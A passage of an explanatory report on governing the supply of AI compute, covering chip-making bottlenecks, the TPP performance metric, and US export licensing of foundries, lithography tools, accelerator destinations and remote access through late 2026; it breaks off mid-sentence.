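# Sharing and licensing chip-making and accelerator capacity to govern the supply of AI compute

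## How AI chips are made, and how their supply can be shared or licensed

Advanced AI systems run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks repeat in huge volume. The best known is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Developers link thousands of accelerators in data centres to train a model and then run it for users, and call the resulting computing power "compute". Only a few companies in a few countries can make the parts of an accelerator, so a government with authority over one of those companies can influence who obtains compute elsewhere. Since 2022, the United States has used this influence to restrict what China can buy. Researchers have proposed using it in other ways, such as supplying chips in return for safety commitments, setting up jointly owned factories, holding reserves and capping production.

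Governments want to limit who holds large amounts of compute partly for safety and partly out of rivalry. The performance of general-purpose models improves predictably with more compute, so the holders of the largest clusters can usually build the most capable models. Such models might help someone design a pathogen or write destructive malware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is practical to control because officials can find, count and withhold it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. On rivalry, the Washington think tank CNAS argues in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that while chips are scarce, every one that goes to China is one fewer for American and allied companies. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms, small but dangerous models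 and smuggling all weaken the case for control.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs chips such as the H100 but does not make them. Like Google, Amazon and AMD, it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms in factories called fabs. Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the computing power that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had a little over a fifth, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei each had about 5% or less. Chip design is therefore concentrated, but Google's share suggests that newcomers with enough money can enter.

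To turn a chip design into circuits, a lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto a coated silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. ASML also has an estimated 98.7% of the market for the best machines of the older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Sterling reported for Reuters in July 2026 (*China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*) that China can neither make nor obtain EUV machines. A state-owned Chinese company was preparing to produce immersion DUV machines, reportedly five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025.

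China does have an EUV prototype, in a laboratory in Shenzhen. It generates the light but, as Tom's Hardware describes it, has yet to expose a wafer. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML's monopoly does not shut China out of advanced chips altogether, however. The Chinese foundry SMIC reaches what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation on ASML's older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is less efficient. (Generations carry names in nanometres, smaller being newer, though the names no longer match any physical dimension.)

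Lithography alternates with etching, coating and cleaning over hundreds of steps, until the wafer holds a grid of logic dies, the processors at the heart of each accelerator. This fabrication stage is the most concentrated part of the supply chain after ASML's lithography machines. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes the H100's processor, fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that about 90% of the most advanced logic production is located in Taiwan and that one of TSMC's six planned fabs in Arizona is running.

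Nobody can add to this capacity quickly, because a new fab takes two to four years to build. TSMC has run its 3-nanometre lines near or above their planned limit since late 2025, in part by putting off maintenance, and customers have booked its 2-nanometre lines through 2028. CNAS attributes the shortage to TSMC and the big memory makers investing less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, for fear of building fabs that nobody would need. A handful of companies have thus already limited the output of accelerators for commercial reasons, without a treaty or regulator.

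Taiwan itself depends on foreign suppliers. The Stimson Center points out that Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need. China, the main target of chip controls, could therefore retaliate by restricting these minerals. The Center also notes that Qatar, the source of 34% of the world's helium, had to halt production during the war in Iran.

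A processor's usefulness depends on the memory that supplies its data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and pass data to it much faster than ordinary memory can. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung, also South Korean, 33%, and the American company Micron 18%. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, but the shares have shifted only among these three firms. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has 10% of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, but does not appear in the HBM figures.

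High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory, and each generation of accelerator carries more of it. HBM rose from roughly half of the cost of an accelerator's components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. All three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out.

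Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one accelerator. In TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), the two sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries short, dense wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. TSMC dominates this step too, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together take 80–85% of its CoWoS output.

Packaging is the step where alternatives to TSMC are closest to ready. NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* quotes an unnamed executive saying that Nvidia was putting billions of dollars into capacity at SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company. Amazon and Google plan to use Intel's packaging for some of their accelerators in 2027 and 2028. Even so, the research firm DIGITIMES expects 85.8% of the high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027 to use TSMC's packaging,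 according to *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

Where a government intervenes in this sequence changes which other products it affects and how soon customers notice. HBM and advanced packaging serve AI almost exclusively, so a limit on either would fall mostly on accelerators. Advanced logic wafers also go into phones, personal computers and network equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used only about 11% of these wafers for AI in 2024 and 2025. In Epoch AI's model, TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so customers would notice a halt in wafer production only about four months later.

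Contract manufacturers then mount the finished accelerators on boards, typically eight H100s to a server, and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work in plants across several countries, while Dell and Supermicro sell complete servers under their own names. No assembler is as dominant as TSMC is in chipmaking. Servers also pass through distributors and resellers, which makes this stage a likely place for diversion, the movement of controlled goods to prohibited users or uses.

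The buyers at the end of the chain are also few. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

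Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, probably more than any other developer, but owned very few of them and rented the rest from cloud companies. A rule that binds only the buyer of a chip would not cover a developer that rents the chip to train models.

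### Measuring a chip's power

A rule about powerful chips needs a measure of power. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to represent each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is

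990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length because accelerators can run faster at lower precision. An H100 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about twice its rate on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same at either precision. Without bit length in the formula, a chip's rating would double or halve depending on the precision the seller quoted. Scores can be added across chips, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s has a TPP of about 15.8 million.

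TPP is a rate, unlike the other common basis for a threshold, which is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. TPP also does not reflect memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but it has 141 gigabytes of HBM rather than 80 and runs large models faster. A government that regulated by TPP alone would treat the two chips the same.

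### The precedent of uranium enrichment

Many proposals for sharing or licensing chip capacity borrow from the nuclear industry, where the sensitive step is enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need low-enriched uranium, with 3–5% uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium has 20% or more, and weapons generally use about 90%. A modern plant feeds uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which raises the proportion of uranium-235 slightly. An operator who wants weapons material can pass the product through again or connect the same machines in a different order. A plant that has made reactor fuel has already done roughly three-quarters of the separation work that a weapon requires, because it has already removed most of the uranium-238. Natural uranium has about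 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 4% has 24. Governments have responded with safeguards (accounting, inspection and monitoring that show whether declared material is going where its owner promised), with multinational companies such as Urenco, and with guaranteed fuel supplies for countries that forgo their own enrichment plants.

Accelerators have a similar double use, since the same chip can train a model for drug discovery or one for cyberattacks. But they differ from reactor fuel, which a country cannot put in a weapon without an enrichment plant. Buying accelerators is closer to buying centrifuges, because the country gets the productive machinery itself.

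### Five questions that tell the arrangements apart

Proposals to govern chip supply can have similar names but give power to quite different people. For each one, it helps to ask who owns the capacity, who operates it, who holds the know-how, who decides where the output goes, and who can cut it off.

In the present supply chain, the owner of a factory or machine does not always control where its output goes or know how to maintain it. Samsung owned and ran its HBM lines, and held the know-how behind them, when it shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. New US export controls then effectively closed that market, as Epoch AI recounts, so a government with no stake in the factories decided where their output could go. SMIC owns and operates lithography machines that ASML knows how to maintain. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would forbid the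 servicing of such machines at SMIC and four other Chinese companies. Its supporters are in effect relying on those companies being unable to keep the machines running without outside help.

Chip-making and accelerator capacity can be shared or licensed. Licensed capacity stays with its owner, who may use or supply it only on conditions that a government or an international body sets. Export licences work this way, including those under US rules for accelerators. A production cap is blunter, because it limits how much the owner may make and can leave the owner free to choose customers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements and found production caps in only two. Under a conditional supply agreement, a customer receives chips for as long as it meets agreed obligations, such as safety testing.

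Shared capacity is capacity that several states or firms own, govern or draw on together. In a joint venture, the partners divide ownership and usually control. In a black-box plant, the owners or the host country receive the output, but the supplier keeps the technology secret from them. A reserve is a stock of chips or computing time that its members share. It can back a supply assurance, which is a promise that a customer who follows the rules will not lose access for political reasons.

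| Arrangement | Who owns the capacity | Who operates it | Who holds the know-how | Who decides where the output goes | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The company | The company | The company | The company, within the licence | The licensing government |
| Conditional supply agreement | The supplier owns the fabs, the customer the delivered chips | Each runs its own | The supplier | Both, by contract | The supplier, for future deliveries |
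| Joint venture | The partners | One partner or a joint company | Whichever partners brought it | The joint board | A partner with a veto, or the host state |
| Black-box plant | The partners or the host | The technology supplier's staff | The technology supplier alone | The owners, by agreement | The technology supplier, or the host by seizing the site |
| Reserve | The members or an international body | A custodian | The original chipmakers | The body, under its release rules | The body, or the state where the stock is |
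| Production limit | The companies | The companies | The companies | The companies, up to the limit | The governments that set the limit |

The entries describe typical cases, and negotiators could combine them, for example by placing a jointly owned plant under an export licence.

Cutting off supply also works differently for chips than for nuclear fuel. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier who refuses to send more will eventually shut it down. An accelerator needs only electricity and upkeep and can run for years, so a supplier who stops deliveries limits a customer's growth but doesn't reduce its existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a developer who received no new chips for a year would end the year with about a quarter of the compute of a rival who began with the same amount.

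## Licences over what chip factories may make

The US government can decide which chips TSMC's main factories ship and to whom, even though the company is Taiwanese and the factories are in Taiwan. Its power to do this comes from the foreign direct product rule, a part of US export law. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the law can cover a foreign-made product with no American parts if the product comes directly from American software or technology, or from a plant whose essential equipment does.

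All advanced fabs meet that description. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) lists three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all need. TSMC must therefore obtain a US licence before it ships certain chips, much as an exporter in California would. A foundry that ignored the requirement would risk its supply of machines, spare parts and software.

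### The foundry rule of January 2025

US controls on powerful chips date from October 2022 and are based on performance. They now cover data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of 5.92 or more. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, well above the 4,800 threshold.

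A foundry often doesn't know the TPP of a chip it makes for someone else. Its contract may forbid it to study the design file, and the file does not readily show how fast the chip will run. Foundries therefore relied heavily on what customers told them. From October 2023 they had to ask more questions about any product with over 50 billion transistors and HBM. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, later concluded that smaller chips could also reach the performance threshold. A customer could order a die just under the limit and then pay a separate packaging firm to build it into a more powerful chip. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the diversion of TSMC-made chips to the Chinese company Huawei exposed this weakness.

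The Bureau's answer, published on 16 January 2025, reversed the burden of proof. A fabricator or packaging firm must now presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption also covers chips with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes. A company that cannot rebut the presumption must follow the licensing rules for accelerators, even if the chip is for a television.

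The first way to rebut the presumption is with a datasheet or other statement from an "approved" or "authorized" chip designer that the chip falls below the performance thresholds. Approved designers are companies that US officials have vetted and listed. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. An authorized designer is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country on one of two US lists of partners, has no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agrees to let the foundry report on its orders.

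A designer with neither status can still use the second route, in which the fabricator packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The third route allows the same attestation from an approved packaging firm. The Bureau named 24 of these at the start, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC. For chips without HBM the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, which makes room for ordinary chips as they grow. (The text gives no figure for 2028.)

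The Bureau chose transistors because a foundry can count them without relying on anyone else's word. The foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. This gives an upper bound that may be well above the true number, so a chip that passes on this estimate must be under the limit. In close cases, the foundry may instead count the transistors by running design software on the layout file.

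Suppose a start-up with neither status orders a networking chip on a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre. The die measures 120 square millimetres, which gives

100 million × 120 = 12 billion transistors.

An approved packaging firm confirms that the package holds one such die, so the foundry can ship the chip without treating it as an accelerator. The start-up then orders a larger chip, with two dies of 200 square millimetres in one package. Each die has 20 billion transistors and would pass alone, but the rule adds up the transistors on every advanced logic die in the package. The total is 40 billion, so the chip fails and is still presumed to be an accelerator, whatever it is for.

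If Apple had designed the second chip, its transistor count would not matter. The foundry could rely on a datasheet from Apple showing, say, 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 800. Whether a given chip needs a licence can therefore depend on which company designed it.

For authorized designers, the foundry also sends the Bureau a report every quarter. The report includes the designer's name and address, a completed vetting form, and the name, model and quarterly sales volume of each chip the rule treats as an accelerator. The form covers common signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. The Bureau gave foundries this work because only a few can make such chips, while there are many designers and packaging firms. It expected just 375 more licence applications a year because most of the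 foundries' business came from designers who already qualified.

### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) argued that the rule covered many chips that nobody could use to train AI. It asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, at least those without HBM. It also proposed exempting multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of prototypes, usually a few hundred dies per design. If the Bureau insisted on a limit, the Association suggested 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer per run.

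Granting these requests would do little harm to security, provided that the limits held across repeat orders. The Association's complaint about packaging raises a harder problem for the rule. A foundry must have the approved packaging firm's attestation before it ships the wafer, but the packaging firm has not yet assembled the product at that point and can attest only to a plan. The check on the finished package, which was the reason for involving packaging firms, therefore depends on the firm following the plan or reporting that the customer has changed it.

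The Association also warned that export controls were leading customers abroad to choose suppliers outside US jurisdiction. Such suppliers are hard to find for advanced fabrication at present, because TSMC and its main rivals all use American tools. The warning is more convincing for older chips and chip-making equipment, where Chinese suppliers are becoming more competitive.

### The changes of 2026

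Authorized status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would keep it only by applying for approval, and then for no more than 180 days. Less than a week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. A company that applies on the last day could remain authorized until late June 2027.

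A more serious gap had opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule treated a suspect chip as an accelerator, but the AI Diffusion Rule was the regulation that required a licence to send accelerators to most countries. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to the Bureau that foundries could no longer be sure whether they had to do the checks before sending unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. He said such exports had supplied Huawei with millions of dies.

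The Bureau of Industry and Security settled the question with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of the rule concerns Chinese companies' use of accelerators in foreign data centres, but it also changes the foundry rule in two ways (National Law Review, 2026). First, designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from a fabricator or packaging firm if they or their ultimate parents are in China or other countries on three US lists of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Second, a fabricator or packaging firm now needs a licence to ship a controlled accelerator to any destination if the accelerator's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

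| Designer of an advanced logic chip | What the foundry needed under the January 2025 rule to avoid accelerator licensing | What it needs since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The designer's statement that the chip is below the performance thresholds | The same |
| Authorized | The same statement, plus quarterly reports | The same, while the status lasts |
| Neither, with a location or parent in China or another named country | A transistor count from the fabricator or an approved packaging firm | No count will do; the designer generally has to gain approved or authorized status |
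| Neither, in any other country | A transistor count from the fabricator or an approved packaging firm | The same |

Companies with headquarters or a parent in China cannot become approved or authorized, so the foundries that make their chips have to seek a licence for each advanced chip or stop making it. The rule can also restrict designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of Israel, which is on neither of the two partner lists. An Israeli company that designs accelerators cannot be authorized, and unless it already had approval when the rule took effect, its foundry needs a licence even to send the chips to an allied country. The company can apply for approval, but the requirement took effect before it had time to do so.

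Foundries reacted within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes two people as saying that TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence. Chinese designers would generally be limited to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC also began checking customers' parent companies, large shareholders and shipping routes more closely. The company said only that it would comply with applicable rules.

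Samsung had also paused some deliveries, the Financial Times reported, and both its pause and TSMC's extended to smartphone chips. TSMC makes processors for the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider expected Washington to license phone chips, but only after delays that could disrupt production, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. Samsung's customers include Baidu's AI-chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's parent ByteDance, though the report did not establish that either had lost shipments.

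The disruption seems to have spread beyond China. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was also holding shipments for non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. A source told Nikkei that the rule would delay many developers worldwide and hurt start-ups in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Foundries had worked under the presumption about 16- and 14-nanometre chips since January 2025, although Tom's Hardware describes it as new. In November they lost the easiest way to clear a small chip from an unlisted customer.

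The case for that change rests on a claim by one of Reuters' sources that some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. The claim is hard to check, and Reuters could not verify how they were doing so. If the source is right, the transistor test was letting through chips useful for AI. That would not be surprising, since a buyer can link many modest chips together and the test applies to each package separately. In January 2025 the Bureau had thought it very unlikely that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip.

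### Foreign-owned fabs in China

A government can also license what goes into a fab. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix run plants in China that depend on American equipment. When the US restricted sales of such equipment to China in 2022, it exempted these plants. The exemption later became "validated end-user" status, which lets a vetted company receive listed goods at a named site without a licence for each shipment. For Samsung and SK Hynix, this status covered everything under US export rules except certain EUV equipment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

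In 2025 the Commerce Department called the arrangement a loophole and withdrew it. TSMC's permission for its Nanjing plant ended on 31 December 2025, as TechRepublic's *US Tightens Chip Controls, Revokes TSMC’s China Export Privileges* (2025) reports. Annual licences have replaced the arrangement. The Department said it would license the plants to keep operating but not to add capacity or upgrade their technology.

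This kind of control can be strong because a fab, unlike an accelerator, depends on continuing deliveries. Its engineers constantly adjust, repair and replace machines. Sanjeev Rana, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, told Liu that applying for a licence at each of these steps would be cumbersome and that the plants would become less competitive over time. He doubted they could keep producing memory chips in the longer term.

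Refusing licences would also hurt other countries. TSMC's Nanjing plant has only about 3% of the company's capacity, but SK Hynix makes around 37% of its NAND memory, which stores data without power, and 35% of its DRAM in China. Samsung makes 30% of its NAND at its Chinese plant. Together the two companies' Chinese plants supply about 15% of the world's NAND and 10% of the world's DRAM. If Washington refused them licences, phone and computer makers everywhere would pay more for memory, which makes a complete refusal less credible than a freeze on expansion.

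The freeze depends on officials being able to tell upkeep from improvement. A replacement machine may be faster than the old one, and engineers can raise a plant's output by tuning equipment they already have. Officials can judge each shipment from its paperwork, but they would need regular production figures or inspections to learn what the plant then makes.

### Lithography machines

Chip-making equipment needs a technical dividing line, just as chips do. For lithography machines bound for China, the US rules apply to every EUV machine and to the better DUV ones. The rules sort DUV machines by two measurements. The first is the smallest feature that a machine can print, which the regulation calculates as 0.25 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of the lens's light-gathering angle. A modern immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an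 aperture of 1.35, so the result is

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres,

which is inside the rule's limit of 45.

The second measurement is overlay, which is how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. If the error is 1.5 nanometres or less, the seller needs a licence for any customer in China. If the error is between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, the controls are narrower and depend largely on which factory or company would receive the machine. Overlay matters because SMIC's repeated exposures of a layer have to line up for the chip to work.

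The rules also restrict upgrades to machines that customers already have. They cover parts that would bring an older immersion machine within either overlay limit and sharpen its resolution, as well as anything designed to make a listed machine process over 1% more wafers per hour. In December 2024 the Bureau extended its controls over foreign-made equipment. It gave 16 companies a special designation, and a machine made abroad with American technology can need a US licence if one of those companies is involved in the sale.

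ASML also needs Dutch government licences for its more advanced machines, so the control depends on cooperation between the United States and the Netherlands. In late 2026 China still cannot buy EUV machines, but its fabs have many immersion machines from earlier sales, which licensing new sales cannot remove. The MATCH Act's servicing ban would use Chinese companies' need for maintenance as leverage, the way Washington already does with the foreign-owned plants.

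### What the licensing office can see

Licences work best when they rely on facts a foundry must know to make a chip. TSMC's customers have to give it the pattern to print, and TSMC knows each die's area, the process used and who placed the order. Because there are so few advanced fabs, officials can change the terms for every chip designer in the world by writing to a handful of companies, as the halted orders of November 2026 showed. New chip-making machines are similarly easy to see because they come from a few suppliers.

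The customer's real identity is harder to establish. A shell company can have a respectable address, and the foundry's vetting form can only prompt questions about who is behind it. TSMC's new checks on shareholders and shipping routes should help, but they make a commercial supplier responsible for investigative work that intelligence agencies find difficult. The foundry also can't see where chips go after they leave, and the presumption binds only fabricators and packaging firms, so tracing where accelerators end up requires separate rules and tracking. The arrangement does not cover Chinese-owned fabs that can work without new American equipment.

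The foundry rule also provides little information on how many accelerators exist. Its quarterly reports cover authorized designers but not approved ones, which include Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, AMD and Amazon, so they omit most of the world's accelerators. The Bureau says it may impose reporting on approved designers if they give it cause for concern. A government that wanted to cap production, or to verify another country's promise to do so, would need those figures routinely.

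The January 2026 rules on chip sales to China also include a condition meant to govern how a foundry divides its output. According to the Federal Register, a licence to sell certain accelerators there requires that production for China not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. To check this, an official would have to know what the foundry would have made without the Chinese order. TSMC could estimate this from its order book, but the quarterly reports required by the foundry rule cover only what it has already sold.

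## Licences over where accelerators go and who may use them

A foundry can't tell where an accelerator goes after it ships, so the United States also licenses where accelerators go and who may use them. A licence can attach to the country that receives the chips, the company that operates the data centre, or the remote customer who rents computing power there, and these can be in three different places. For instance, a Chinese company can train a model on accelerators that a Singaporean operator keeps in Malaysia. A ban on exports to China would not prevent this, and although a ban on exports to Malaysia would, Malaysian hospitals and universities would also lose access to the chips.

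### Rationing by country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a few days before leaving office, was the fullest plan for rationing accelerators by country. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies would have almost unrestricted access, and China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo would have none. The rest formed a middle tier, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes as stretching from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. This tier included India, Israel and Poland.

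Each middle-tier country had an allowance for the years 2025 to 2027, set at a total TPP of 790 million. Officials would normally approve licences until a country's imports reached that figure and normally refuse them afterwards, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The exact rating of an H100 is 15,832, so the allowance came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

Every country in the tier had the same cap, so India would have received no more than Switzerland. A country could double its cap through an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025). Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count toward the cap.

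Each customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Defense One (2025) reported that this exemption would speed up shipments to universities, medical institutions and research organisations. It would also have spared officials a lot of paperwork, but it was open to abuse. Thirty front companies, each ordering just under the limit, could have imported about 50,000 chips in one year, which was the whole country's allowance for three years.

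Large buyers could also get around the allowance by having US officials vet them as data-centre operators. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two kinds of status. A company from a closely allied country could gain "universal" status and place up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in a middle-tier country. A company from any country outside the embargoed group could gain "national" status and buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

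In return, operators had to meet security requirements for their ownership, staff, suppliers and computer systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) adds that a vetted operator's purchases would not count against the host country's allowance.

A single vetted company could therefore buy over six times as much as all the unvetted companies in its country together. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for middle-tier companies, warned that those without the status would have to race one another for the national quota. Although the rule sorted countries into tiers, any large project would have depended mainly on the operator's licence.

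Rhodium Group inferred that the administration wanted to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. Big American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their compute at home. A second aim was to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

The rule gave companies 120 days to comply. On 12 May 2025, days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and from US partners and allies. The Bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and acknowledged that it "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).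 So there is no evidence on whether national quotas would have held, or whether middle-tier countries would have turned to Chinese suppliers.

### H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, US officials presumed that they would refuse any licence to sell advanced accelerators to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy, and officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth measures the speed of the memory, which TPP leaves out. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. The Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (BIS, 2026).

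The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from American users of chips of a similar or newer generation. It must also list any remote users in China and seven other countries, describe the buyer's physical security, and confirm that no military user will have access.

The promise about foundry capacity is hard to interpret during a shortage, because a wafer that goes to a Chinese order could usually have gone to an American one. An exporter could rarely sign under a strict reading, but under a looser one it could sign as long as no American customer was waiting longer than usual. The companion promise about delays allows for normal lead times, which suggests that officials intended the looser reading. The capacity promise also comes from the exporter, although the foundry allocates the wafers.

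A separate cap is much easier to check. Shipments of a product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, about ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country. Because the cap depends on past American sales, it stops growing when American buyers move on to newer chips.

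An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, and must do so in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan enter the country on their way to China. The day after the Bureau released the rule, the president imposed a 25% tariff on imports of these chips unless they were for approved uses in the United States. The tariff in effect carries out his earlier statement that a quarter of H200 sales to China would be "paid to" the United States (Mondaq, 2026).

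The relaxation applies only to users located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data centre in Singapore, officials still apply a presumption of denial. So in early 2026, a Chinese company had a better chance of a licence for chips in Shanghai than for chips abroad.

### Renting instead of buying

However, Chinese companies could rent accelerators abroad that they could not buy. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not state whether this covered chips in a foreign data centre that rented their computing power to a Chinese customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had advised that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

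The market responded quickly, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had recently added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said some of the new capacity served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

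Renting accelerators gives a Chinese developer the same processing power for training a model as owning them would, and spares it the cost of building a data centre. However, the operator can end the contract and may be able to observe some of what the developer does.

### The limit on remote access

The interim rule of 19 November 2026, which also tightened the foundry checks, was mainly a response to these rentals. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that government officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

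The rule starts with the seller of the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced accelerators are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. Measured in H100s, the limit is

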